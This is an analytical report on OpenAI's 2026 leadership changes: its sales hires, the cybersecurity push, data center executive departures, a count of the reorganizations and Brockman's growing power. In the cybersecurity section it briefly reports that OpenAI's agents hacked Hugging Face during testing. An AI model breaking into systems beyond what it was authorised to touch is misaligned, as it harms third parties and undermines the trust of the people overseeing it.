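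Rajic brought in sales executives from other companies. On September 17 OpenAI hired Brian McCarthy as vice president of worldwide sales, a new position. McCarthy had worked for Rajic at AppDynamics and later led global revenue at the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August. Rajic also recruited Mark Fleming and Jaime Patel from the data company Snowflake, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said McCarthy would help build the sales team and expand business sales, including overseas.

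New leaders with a shared method may work together more easily than the previous group did. But current and former employees had already told Fortune that the constant change was exhausting, and the rebuilding brought more of it. One source wondered whether Rajic would still be at OpenAI in 12 to 18 months.

In mid-September, less than a month after Rajic joined OpenAI, data from the financial technology company Ramp showed businesses spending more on OpenAI's new Astra model than on Anthropic's Fable, according to Forlini. The comparison covers only those two models. OpenAI's business sales also more than doubled in the year to the end of September, but Dresser was in charge for most of that time. It is too early to tell from these figures whether the new sales organization works better than the old one.

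### The move into cybersecurity

OpenAI's other main change was to seek customers who want AI to find weaknesses in their systems and prevent attacks. Its main program for them is Daybreak, which it expanded into several levels of access on August 10, three days before announcing Rajic's appointment. Voss had described cybersecurity as a priority in July. Rajic therefore did not start this push, although his years at Zscaler and Wiz probably helped him get the job.

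Brockman personally promoted the cybersecurity business. OpenAI invited 300 security leaders to its headquarters on September 3, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected him to announce wider access to the company's tools for critical infrastructure. By November, he and Friar had said in an interview that cybersecurity would be a bigger opportunity for OpenAI than coding, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026). Several people who had talked to Brockman described him as very enthusiastic about the field.

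Almost every large organization already pays for security, and Rajic knows many of the buyers. A strong position in security would also give OpenAI a way into companies where programmers prefer Claude Code.

Selling these tools is harder than selling a coding agent, though. OpenAI can offer Codex to almost anyone, but it has to check who gets its strongest hacking abilities, which is why Daybreak has different levels of access. These checks slow sales, and some potential customers won't qualify. Buyers also have to trust OpenAI with knowledge of their security weaknesses. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face during testing. The break-in showed how capable the models were, but it also gave cautious security chiefs a reason to hesitate.

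Brockman and Friar's prediction is hard to assess because OpenAI has not published sales figures for Daybreak. Less than a week after their remarks appeared, The Information's *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry* questioned how the company would achieve this. Coding is a demanding comparison because Anthropic built its lead in that business and OpenAI had reorganized its own products around it in May.

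## April to August 2026: changes among the data center leadership

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in August 2026 after 17 months. In March, OpenAI had placed a vice president, Sachin Katti, between him and Brockman in the reporting line, and by the time Malone left, three other executives had taken over his duties. Several leaders of the Stargate data center program had already left in the spring.

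These managers ranked below Simo, Lightcap and Dresser, but OpenAI's growth depended heavily on their work. Brockman had said in the spring that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, and the company planned to spend far more on computing than it earned.

### What OpenAI plans to spend

In February OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. A July investor presentation raised this to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Shilov (2026) reported the same total in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The new total is about 17 times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the total covers 2026 to 2030, spending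 would average about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

Press reports give several other figures. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) described a smaller increase, and some outlets still used $600 billion in October. The $856 billion figure is the best available because it comes from a document OpenAI showed to investors, though the company has not published it.

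OpenAI can revise its projections, but it may have to pay for capacity it has already agreed to buy. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion in mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This count comes from a small website and may be too high because it includes some deals at their maximum value. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms for most of these contracts, so it is hard to tell how much it would owe if its growth slowed.

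The head of data centers helps turn this money into working sites, which requires finding land and electricity, designing buildings that can power and cool the chips, and getting the servers running on schedule. If a site's power arrives late, OpenAI may have expensive chips that it cannot use. Malone had worked on such problems for about 17 years at Google and Meta and had a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT, according to IT之家's *在职约17个月：曝OpenAI数据中心负责人马隆已离职* (2026).

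### The March reorganization

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The plan included OpenAI building and running its own sites. According to *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026), OpenAI gave up that approach later in 2025 because of problems with financing and the joint venture's structure, and turned mainly to renting computing power from other companies.

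Katti joined OpenAI in November 2025 from Intel, where he had been chief technology and AI officer. He thought construction was too slow for an AI company. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* quotes him as saying: "It's a three-year cycle. But our needs are changing every three months." He also said that lenders were understandably cautious about paying for a boom that might end badly.

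On March 16 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the changes, that OpenAI had reorganized its computing staff after deciding to rent more servers. According to Deep News' summary of that report, *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, Malone and Peter Hoeschele had each run a data center team and reported to Brockman. OpenAI had organized the teams by project, so each could work on several stages of the same site. The reorganization divided the work by type into three groups, all under Katti, who reported to Brockman.

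Malone became joint head of the group that designed data centers and server clusters, with Adrian Caulfield, a former engineering head at Microsoft. Hoeschele ran the group that handled deals with cloud providers and chip companies. Nick Saddock, who came from Google's parent company, managed the sites that other companies were building for OpenAI. He took over the work of Keith Heyde, a strong supporter of building data centers in-house who had recently left.

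Under the new structure, one executive, Katti, could compare all the ways of getting more computing power. If a cloud company offered servers sooner than a new building could open, he could change the plan without asking Brockman to settle a dispute between two teams. But Malone and Hoeschele no longer reported directly to the president.

### The Stargate leaders who left in April

Hoeschele left within four weeks, by April 10. Two colleagues from the Stargate program, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, were preparing to leave too. OpenAI acknowledged the departures and pointed to its earlier leadership change in the computing group, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*.

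Early reports said all three were joining the same unnamed startup. In July, 智东西 reported that they had gone to Meta instead. In October, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that Hoeschele had joined Meta with two former colleagues, but cited a trade publication that named them as Hemani and Heyde. Hoeschele's and Hemani's moves are therefore better supported than Saharan's. Both lists could be right if four people went to Meta, and the startup plan may have fallen through.

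The three left as OpenAI was cutting back the kind of project they had worked on. It had shelved an expansion of its Texas campus and put its British site on hold. 智东西 suggested that Meta might take over the Texas expansion, in which case people who already knew the project would be especially useful. The change of strategy probably made Meta's offer more attractive, but none of the three has publicly given that reason.

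### Malone's exit and the division of his job

The Wall Street Journal reported in late August that Malone had left, and OpenAI confirmed it. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason or said where he was going, and he did not immediately answer a message from Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*.

His duties already belonged to other people. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* named three executives:

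| Executive | Part of the work |
|---|---|
| Uday Ruddarraju | The data center team |
| Brent Mayo | Building and delivering sites |
| Spas Lazarov | Data center engineering |

Ruddarraju and Mayo had both worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Lazarov was a former director at Apple. TechRadar also mentioned an unnamed chief technology officer for computing capacity as if he were a fourth person, but Constantin later explained that this was Ruddarraju. OpenAI had declined to name him in August, although he had announced the job himself on LinkedIn in July, according to Kulkarni (2026), in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*.

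Accounts also differ on when Malone lost his place under Brockman. TechRadar puts the change only weeks before he left, but The Information described it in March. The March date is more reliable because it comes from reporting done at the time. OpenAI's statements don't settle the question. Outlook Business quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had reorganized its infrastructure staff "earlier this year", while Fortune quoted the company as saying it had done so "recently".

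OpenAI probably made the changes in two steps. Katti became Malone's boss in March, and OpenAI then divided the work further around July, when Ruddarraju was promoted. *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) supports this order. It is unclear when Mayo and Lazarov took over their parts of the work, or what happened to Caulfield and Saddock, whose duties in March overlapped with Mayo's and Lazarov's.

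### Whether the reorganization pushed Malone out

At the start of 2026, Malone ran his own team and could take problems straight to the president. After March, he had to persuade Katti first, and he shared control of a group that handled only design. By August, Lazarov led the engineering and Ruddarraju led the data center team. The press still called Malone the head of data centers, but he had few decisions left to make.

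Each of these changes could make sense by itself. OpenAI's spending plans had grown enormously since Malone joined, and the work may have become too much for one person. OpenAI said it had reorganized to support the "scale and pace" of the work, which fits that explanation. But a manager who loses authority, even for good reasons, may prefer to work somewhere else.

TechCrunch argued, in an analysis that Сизов published in Ukrainian, that it was not surprising for a senior executive to leave after suddenly landing several rungs lower. That was the journalist's inference. OpenAI told TechCrunch only that the exit came after the reorganization. "Several rungs" is also more than the evidence supports, because the only confirmed change is one new layer between Malone and Brockman. There would have been two if Malone came under Ruddarraju in July, but no one has reported that he did.

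Hoeschele's case gives the argument some support. Two managers stopped reporting directly to Brockman in March, and both had left by the end of August. But Hoeschele joined Meta with at least one colleague, so an attractive outside offer may explain his exit equally well.

Malone could also have decided to leave before July, and OpenAI may have divided his job for that reason. This is a less plausible explanation for the March change, since he stayed for another five months. OpenAI may even have asked him to leave, as it reportedly asked Dresser to do the same month, but nobody has reported this about Malone. The Next Web's more ordinary explanation was that people often leave such intense jobs once they have earned their shares.

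The Next Web also linked the exit to what it saw as a move away from construction, which would leave less for someone like Malone to do. It based this on the Journal's report that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease entire data centers and that other people were leading the effort.

That reading has a problem, because OpenAI had already moved away from construction by March, when it was renting servers from cloud companies that design and run their own buildings. The August plans to lease whole buildings would give OpenAI more control over what goes inside, which brought it closer again to the work Malone knew. OpenAI was also planning a $30 billion site in Georgia, which Constantin describes as the first that the company designed and led itself. OpenAI needed data center designers at least as much in August as in March, but it had chosen other people to lead them. The loss of authority therefore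 explains Malone's exit better than a lack of suitable work does.

### Ruddarraju replaces Katti

After a short time in charge, Katti announced on LinkedIn on October 14 that he had "decided to move on to build something new" (Kumar, 2026, *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI "to build something new"*). His last day was to be November 15, after which he would stay on as an adviser. A spokesperson said Ruddarraju would lead the whole computing organization. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reported that the business leaders under Katti kept their jobs.

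Katti had overseen deals that, by his account, secured more than ten gigawatts of new capacity for OpenAI during his year there. One of the largest projects was an eight-gigawatt campus in Ohio with Nvidia and SB Energy, for which Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease and power payments. Such a guarantee makes a site easier to finance because Nvidia would have to cover the payments if OpenAI could not. It also suggests that OpenAI's building plans depended heavily on its suppliers' credit.

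Since July, Katti had also run GPT-Infra, a project that uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as designing chips. Richard Ho, who leads the company's own chip development, took over the project. Katti had started running it in the same month that Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for compute, so OpenAI may already have been preparing to change who ran infrastructure, but the evidence is thin, and Katti presented the departure as his own decision.

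The table follows the main duties through both changes. "Probable" marks names that the reports imply but do not state.

| Work | Mid-March | Late August | After Katti's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership of infrastructure | Katti | Katti | Ruddarraju |
| Data center design and engineering | Malone and Caulfield | Lazarov | Lazarov (probable) |
| Building and delivering sites | Saddock | Mayo | Mayo (probable) |
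| Deals with cloud and chip companies | Hoeschele | Katti (probable) | Ruddarraju (probable) |
| Custom chips | Ho | Ho | Ho |

Ruddarraju joined OpenAI in July 2025. At xAI he had worked on training Grok 3 with 100,000 chips, so he knew how to make a huge cluster work. The new job also involves negotiating with suppliers, landlords and lenders. Ruddarraju praised how Katti had maintained the company's commercial partnerships and told Bloomberg that he would now have to spend more time on them himself.

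## How many reorganizations there were and what they had in common

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had made seven changes to the reporting lines of whole functions, such as products, sales, safety or computing. The total rises to ten with dissolved teams included, and to 13 with changes to individual senior jobs as well. Another change to senior jobs followed in October. Journalists have reported lower figures and rarely defined what they were counting.

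### The published figures

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had gone through nearly half a dozen reorganizations that year. Two Chinese-language summaries, 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026) and 环球网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼加紧筹备IPO之际* (2026), gave the number as "nearly six", while 龙玥 gave it as "nearly five". "Nearly six" is the closer translation. None of the three lists the reorganizations, so it is unclear which ones the newspaper counted.

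By September, British coverage put the number of reorganizations at more than five, which taken literally is slightly higher than the August figure. It is probably the same estimate in different words, because no further change of that size is known from the weeks in between.

Other sources counted personnel changes. 智东西 listed 13 between April and July 13, with 11 leaders leaving and two changing responsibilities. Сизов put the number of departures at more than a dozen by late August. These lists contain little information about structure. For example, Weil, Peebles and Narayanan all left on the same day in April, but only Weil's departure coincided with the breakup of a group.

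Headlines can also lead to double counting. *OpenAI Loses Three Top Executives in a Single Day* describes the April 3 memo, yet none of the three left the company that day. Simo went on leave, Lightcap changed roles and Rouch gave up the marketing post. News outlets reported Simo and Lightcap as departures again in July and August.

### A count under three definitions

No single change in 2026 affected every reporting line at OpenAI, so this section uses "company-wide" loosely. In the table, a change to reporting lines means that a whole function got a new structure or a new superior. A dissolved team is one whose members moved to other groups. A changed senior role is a new or divided job for an existing executive, outside any larger change. The table leaves out simple replacements, such as Rajic's arrival as revenue chief.

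| Date in 2026 | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Each main product gets a general manager | Reporting lines |
| About February | Mission alignment team disbanded | Dissolved team |
| March 16 (reported) | Computing staff regrouped under Katti | Reporting lines |
| March 19 | Brockman takes temporary charge of the product overhaul | Senior role |
| March 24 | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | Reporting lines |
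| April 3 | Simo's, Lightcap's and Rouch's duties divided | Reporting lines |
| April 17 | OpenAI for Science broken up | Dissolved team |
| May 15 | Product organization rebuilt as four units | Reporting lines |
| July 9 | Simo's job divided and sales moved under Brockman | Reporting lines |
| July 10 (reported) | Safety teams placed under Glaese | Reporting lines |
| About July | Malone's job divided among three executives | Senior role |
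| End of July | Preparedness team split up (OpenAI disputes this) | Dissolved team |
| Mid-August | Jiao becomes head of life sciences | Senior role |
| October 14 | Katti's duties pass to Ruddarraju and Ho | Senior role |

The totals are as follows.

| Definition | By mid-August | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to reporting lines only | 7 | 7 |
| Those plus dissolved teams | 10 | 10 |
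| Those plus changed senior roles | 13 | 14 |

If OpenAI did not disband the Preparedness team, as it says, the counts in the second and third rows are each one too high. Sora's team is not in the table because OpenAI moved the whole team to robotics and world models.

The count of seven changes to reporting lines is also debatable. Altman's handover of safety in March was easy to overlook because he told staff about it on the day OpenAI dropped Sora. A reporter could also reasonably treat the changes made public on July 9 and July 10 as one. Leaving out the handover and combining the July changes gives five, and doing only one gives six. The Financial Times was therefore probably counting changes to reporting lines and little else.

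The January and May changes covered only products, but Simo's division had more than half of OpenAI's staff. Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) quotes WIRED describing the May change as a plan to "reorganize the company".

One reported demotion dates from 2025. Peers wrote in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* in April 2026 that Altman had made Friar, the finance chief, report to one of his subordinates, but Friar had been reporting to Simo since August 2025.

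There was no known general reorganization between September and early December. Katti's departure came closest. It was slightly more than a replacement because Ho took over one of Katti's projects, but the managers below Katti kept their jobs. Reporters may have missed other changes.

### Strategy, illness and performance

OpenAI made five of the seven changes to reporting lines for strategic reasons: the product reorganizations of January and May, the regrouping of the computing staff, and the two changes to who oversaw safety.

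Illness led to the other two, on April 3 and July 9, although it does not explain Lightcap's move.

As early as February, the Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report, linked departures to OpenAI's strategy of concentrating on its chatbot. In it, Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's advantage had "shifted from research to user behaviour". On that view, giving product executives more authority made sense, even if some researchers left. Axios likewise thought strategy explained the summer's departures better than the general movement of staff between AI companies.

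The year was less orderly than the word "strategy" can make it sound. OpenAI gave ChatGPT and Codex separate managers in January, then put their engineers under one person in May. It moved Dresser under Simo in April, then under Brockman in July. A company following one plan would probably not have reversed itself so quickly. DT Next's *High-wire act*, a feature published in June, mentions growing criticism of Altman's "mutable management style", which may explain some of the reversals.

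Poor performance is much harder to establish as a cause. The main evidence is the unnamed source's claim to Axios that underperforming leaders were being cleared out, and reports that Brockman dismissed Dresser. According to 凤凰网科技, an investor with a large stake in OpenAI told the Financial Times that some people had left for health reasons and others as part of a clear-out. The investor named nobody and would benefit if potential shareholders saw the turnover as good for the company.

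There is also no good evidence that a disagreement caused any of the seven changes to reporting lines. Robinson did resign over the way OpenAI releases models, and Peebles criticized too narrow a focus as he left, but neither was running one of the company's main functions.

### Length of service and successors

The table covers eight executives who left in 2026 and whose time at OpenAI is known at least roughly.

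| Executive | Time at OpenAI | Most likely reason for leaving | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | 8 years | New venture, after a reduced role | Dresser and Kwon, from April |
| Johannes Heidecke | About 5 years | Unclear | Jain, under Glaese |
| Chris Malone | 17 months | Loss of authority | Ruddarraju, Mayo and Lazarov |
| Sachin Katti | 1 year | New venture | Ruddarraju and Ho |
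| Fidji Simo | 11 months | Illness | Brockman, Kwon and Friar |
| Chloé Bakalar | Under 1 year | Unclear | Not reported |
| Denise Dresser | 8 months | Reported dismissal | Rajic |
| Barret Zoph | 5 months, on his return | Unclear | Dresser and Turley (probable) |

Six of the eight had been at OpenAI for less than a year and a half. Hayden Field argued in The Verge's interview that losing someone after eight months does less damage than losing a veteran such as Lightcap, which is probably true of any one departure. But 凤凰网科技 noted that Altman had built a new executive team after the 2023 crisis to make the company's management more professional. Simo and Dresser were among its most prominent members, so part of this effort had to start again when they left.

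Dresser may have lost a lot of compensation by leaving within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). She could still have decided to go, but a financial penalty makes the reports that she was dismissed a little more believable.

The people who gained the most had generally been at OpenAI much longer. Brockman co-founded it, Chen joined in 2018 and Kwon joined in 2021. The exceptions were Ruddarraju, who arrived in July 2025, and Rajic, who came from outside. When experienced managers hired from other companies left, OpenAI often handed their work to people Altman already knew well.

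OpenAI also tended to divide jobs. Simo's duties went to three executives, as did Malone's, while Lightcap's went to two. Dividing a job is quicker than finding a successor, and it lets a company give each part to someone who understands it. The drawback is that someone more senior has to resolve problems that involve more than one part. After July, for example, a disagreement between Friar and Brockman about how much to spend on a new product would presumably have gone to Altman. A year earlier, Simo could have settled the same question between her own subordinates.

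### Did executives change jobs before they left?

According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the Financial Times report, insiders saw a worrying pattern of executives moving to new or vaguely defined jobs and later leaving the company. The examples were Lightcap, Weil and Achiam.

Lightcap and Achiam fit the pattern well. Lightcap announced his exit four months after moving to "special projects", and Achiam left about five months after becoming chief futurist. Weil, who moved from chief product officer to OpenAI for Science, is a weaker example because that group had products, staff and a clear purpose, and he left when OpenAI broke it up.

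Hoeschele and Malone partly fit the pattern. Both had narrower jobs under Katti after March, but those jobs were clearly defined and OpenAI needed someone to do them.

Most of the other well-known departures don't match:

- Simo kept her title until she resigned because of illness.
- Dresser received a larger and clearer job in April.
- Katti took on an extra project in July and still ran all of infrastructure.
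- Narayanan, Heidecke and Bakalar are not known to have changed jobs shortly before leaving.
- Peebles lost his product, and his team had a new subject for only about three weeks before he left.
- Zoph's job seems to have shrunk as others took over parts of it, but there is no report of a new post.

The pattern clearly describes two of these 13 departures and partly describes three more. It also leaves out people who changed jobs and stayed. Turley moved from ChatGPT to business products in May, Scandinaro moved from Preparedness to research on self-improving AI, and neither is known to have left. Insiders guessing who might leave next would more readily remember Lightcap than Turley.

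Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show who wanted the change. A company may offer an executive a vague job because it wants them to leave without a public dismissal, but the executive may also have wanted the change, as Lightcap may have.

### How Brockman's role grew

The Verge's August profile, *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now*, described Brockman as having "quietly amassed power" while other executives left. This was a large change for him. He gave up most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, and took a short leave in 2024, according to Сизов's version of a TechCrunch article.

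At the start of 2026, Brockman oversaw computing. Katti's appointment in March left him with fewer people to manage directly but the same responsibilities. He temporarily took on the product overhaul on March 19 and all of product on April 3. His control of product became official on May 15, and he also took charge of sales on July 9.

In August, Brockman chose a new head of sales. Parekh, who summarized the profile, noted that OpenAI's announcement of Dresser's departure quoted Brockman rather than Altman. By then, The Verge considered Brockman the company's day-to-day operational leader.

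Simo's leave and resignation expanded Brockman's authority, but Parekh's claim that each wave of departures did so is not true of the year as a whole. Rouch's duties went to Briggs under Kwon, and Heidecke's went to Jain under Glaese. Dresser's exit let Brockman pick a successor but gave him no new function, since he already supervised sales. Brockman gained oversight of Lightcap's former commercial work indirectly, because Dresser took it over in April and began reporting to Brockman in July.

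The product and infrastructure teams reported to Greg Brockman. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs much of the product organization, told TechCrunch in late August that he likes to say everyone reports to Greg at the end of the day, but that doesn't describe the whole company. Chen ran research and, through Glaese, the safety teams. Friar ran finance, and Kwon ran strategy, government work and marketing. None of the three is known to report to Brockman.

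"What isn't he in charge of, really?" Field asked in the interview. He didn't run some important functions, including training the models, judging their safety and deciding how to pay for everything. But his control of computing power gave him some influence over research too.

Putting so much under one person has a practical limit. Field expected tension because consumer products, business sales and health have different needs and handle data differently. Brockman would have to understand all of them well enough to choose between them, while also running the data center program and meeting customers.

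### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was moving at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to change its organization. It said the recent departures were part of streamlining before the IPO, according to 凤凰网科技. The company declined to discuss the wider changes with TechCrunch.

On CNBC on August 17, Brockman called OpenAI "a very resilient organization." He said the company had been through eras with different sets of leaders and was stronger for it. "I'm constant, Sam is a constant," he said, in remarks quoted in The Verge's interview.

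His record supports a good part of this. OpenAI lost most of its best-known technical leaders after 2023, then released far more capable models. It released GPT-5.6, the combined app and Astra in 2026, during the period of greatest turnover. The two founders were a little less constant than he suggested, since Altman was fired in 2023 and Brockman took leave in 2024, but both soon came back.

The argument is weaker as reassurance to investors, because if continuity rests on two people, the company depends heavily on both of them staying and agreeing. Field thought Brockman's answer was mostly something he had to say. Her sources who study technology IPOs said that companies often change executives before a listing, but that so many top executives leaving in such a short time was unusual and looked bad.

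Streamlining is also a doubtful explanation for some of the changes. Field and Parekh both suggested that leaving senior posts empty saves money before an IPO, but executive pay is small compared with OpenAI's spending on computing, so the savings cannot have mattered much. OpenAI also filled several of the posts and hired more sales leaders, some into new positions. Having fewer people between Altman and the product teams may well have made decisions faster, but that is a different benefit from having a smaller management team.

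Altman sounded less confident than Brockman. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he said in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reported that he mentioned product direction as one area. He was explaining why Anthropic had pulled ahead, not apologizing for the reorganizations. But if OpenAI had chosen the wrong products, some of the changes to the teams building them corrected those mistakes, and its willingness to reorganize was useful.

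### The effect on staff

Two people told the Financial Times that employees were exhausted and frustrated by the constant restructuring, and that some saw the summer's tender offer as a way out. According to 凤凰网科技, some employees also thought the changes exposed poor management at a critical time before the IPO. Fortune separately heard similar complaints of exhaustion from current and former employees.

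The frequent changes in management help explain why people were tired. Someone selling ChatGPT to businesses began the year under Dresser, who probably answered to Lightcap. In April Dresser took over all the commercial teams and was supposed to answer to Simo, who was on leave. In July Dresser began answering to Brockman, and in late August Rajic replaced Dresser and introduced a different sales method. That salesperson had four different chains of command in eight months without changing jobs. Each new manager may want new reports, rank customers differently or cancel a project the previous one had approved.

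An engineer on ChatGPT had a similar year. Simo's January reorganization gave the product a general manager. Brockman took over from Simo in April and merged the ChatGPT and Codex teams under Sottiaux in May. Field said employees were "probably feeling weird" about having new bosses and moving between teams, and thought productivity would suffer in the short term even if the changes made sense. She presented this as her own judgment, not as something employees had told her.

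It is not known how widespread the frustration was. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to The Information, and reporters quoted only a handful. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists. The tender offer is ambiguous evidence, because contented employees with several million dollars in shares also have good reason to sell some. Monthly resignation figures for each team would be much more useful, but OpenAI has not published them.

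The company's results don't settle the matter either. Work continued through the disruption, with business sales growing quickly over the summer and product teams still releasing software. But much of that work had begun before the biggest changes, and exhausted people can meet deadlines for a while before they slow down or leave.

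## What the evidence shows about rivalry among executives

The mid-August Financial Times article that described exhausted employees also reported that OpenAI's executives were competing for Altman's attention in a highly political atmosphere. Only one unnamed person made that claim. 凤凰网科技's long summary of the article describes the person as familiar with power inside the company, and 龙玥's shorter summary also attributes the claim to a single source. Neither summary names the competing executives or describes a meeting or decision in which they competed.

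凤凰网科技 put the competition for Altman's attention in its headline, which made one person's description look like an established fact. In its quoted replies, OpenAI defended its pace and its willingness to reorganize but didn't address the claim.

The claim is believable, partly because of how Altman works. The Verge reported in an August 2025 article, which techyes reposted, that he seemed more interested in raising money for computing power than in running a large company day to day. After Simo left, Brockman, Friar, Kwon and Chen had no shared boss below Altman. Executives who need decisions from a boss with those priorities will compete for his time even if they get along, so the claim could be accurate without showing much personal rivalry.

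There is much better evidence that parts of the company competed for resources. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). The argument over computing power that Field described is another example. Such disputes can set executives against each other, but they would happen in any AI company that is short of chips.

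### Simo's influence as an adviser

Two people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that Simo was still active behind the scenes and talked to staff almost every day. The person who described the competition for attention said, in rough translation, that she was still pulling the strings. OpenAI replied that Simo was carrying out her advisory role as planned.

Daily contact is compatible with OpenAI's reply, because the people Simo had hired had ordinary reasons to ask her for advice. The article appeared only five weeks after she gave up her full-time job, and she had personally recruited many of the people who stayed. 智东西 lists Dave Dugan, who ran advertising sales, Glen Coates, who was responsible for the app platform, and Ashley Alexander, whom Brockman put in charge of consumer products in May. In January Simo had hired Cynthia Gaylor, a former finance chief of DocuSign, to handle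 corporate finance and investor relations under Friar.

To control decisions from behind the scenes, Simo would have to do something more, such as make or block a decision that now belonged to someone else. No report identifies such a decision. Dresser's exit suggests otherwise, because Simo had hired Dresser and expanded her job, and Brockman reportedly dismissed Dresser in August. Simo may have agreed with the dismissal, but she evidently didn't prevent it.

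Before Simo's leave, some employees worried that her arrival had shifted power from research to product teams, and perhaps from Altman to her, according to 智东西's summary of reporting by The Information. She had become deeply involved in fundraising, which Altman used to lead, and was a main contact for people outside the company. Her job also overlapped with that of Kevin Weil, who stopped being chief product officer in October 2025. Someone who already thought Simo had too much influence could easily see her daily conversations as proof that she had kept it.

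### Sarah Friar's disagreements with Altman

The reports about Friar, the finance chief, are better sourced. The Information published the original article on April 5, two days after Simo announced her leave. Its main claims were that Friar doubted the company's plans and that Altman had left her out of important discussions.

Friar reportedly told some colleagues earlier in 2026 that OpenAI would not be ready to go public that year, because it still had procedural and organizational work to do and its spending commitments were risky. She was reportedly unsure whether the company needed to spend so much on servers, or whether its slowing revenue growth could support the cost. This account came from one person who had spoken to her, and is quoted in Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, a hostile commentary. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*,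 Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter, although OpenAI expected to spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash.

At least one witness supported the second claim. Altman had discussed server spending with a major investor without Friar, and Nusca quotes a participant as calling her absence "notable and awkward" because she had joined an earlier conversation on the subject. 智东西 adds that another person, who attended senior meetings with Altman, found it unusual that Friar was not invited to one about major financial decisions. Someone who worked closely with both executives said that Friar had a hard job because Altman wanted to push capital spending as far as possible. The article had up to four sources on the relationship, though some of them may be the same person.

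In a joint response, Altman and Friar said they were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing power and had both been directly involved in "every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI's Executives Divided on its IPO?* attributes the statement to a spokesperson for the two.

The statement partly contradicts The Information's account, since it is hard to help make every important computing decision while missing the main discussions. But Friar could have worked on a decision and still missed a particular conversation with an investor. The quoted passages also don't mention the IPO date, which was the clearest disagreement in The Information's report. The executives later jointly called the Wall Street Journal's article on missed targets and Friar's spending worries "ridiculous".

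Friar's earlier public remarks support part of the report. In November 2025 she told the Journal that the company was not planning an IPO for the time being. She also said that Altman often pushed her, but that this motivated her more than it worried her. She sounded closer to Altman on computing, which Business Chief quotes her calling "the big competitive weapon". She could believe that more computing power brings in revenue and still doubt how much the company should promise to buy.

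Commentators disagreed about how unusual this was. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Zitron he could not recall another finance chief of a major technology company objecting to its IPO plans. 智东西 compared the friction to a dispute at Airbnb in 2017 and 2018, which ended with the finance chief leaving. In *OpenAI’s Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen*, Friedman thought a company could cope with a cautious finance chief or an odd reporting line, but that having both, along with exclusion from important discussions and a short timetable, was a problem.

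A finance chief is supposed to question spending, and Friar had relevant experience from taking Square and Nextdoor public. The disagreement is weak evidence of rivalry because she was not reported to be seeking any of Altman's authority. Leaving her out of meetings would be more serious, because it would have made her job harder to do.

Friar's move under Simo adds little to the case, because it came months before the doubts she reportedly expressed in 2026.

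In April, Martin Peers wrote in The Information's newsletter that Friar seemed "vulnerable to replacement" and that she and Altman could hardly pitch an IPO together credibly. But in July she took on some of Simo's duties. Two people told CNBC that in August she told employees OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She was still finance chief in early December, when *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (中财网, 2026) reported her remarks about investors at a San Francisco event.

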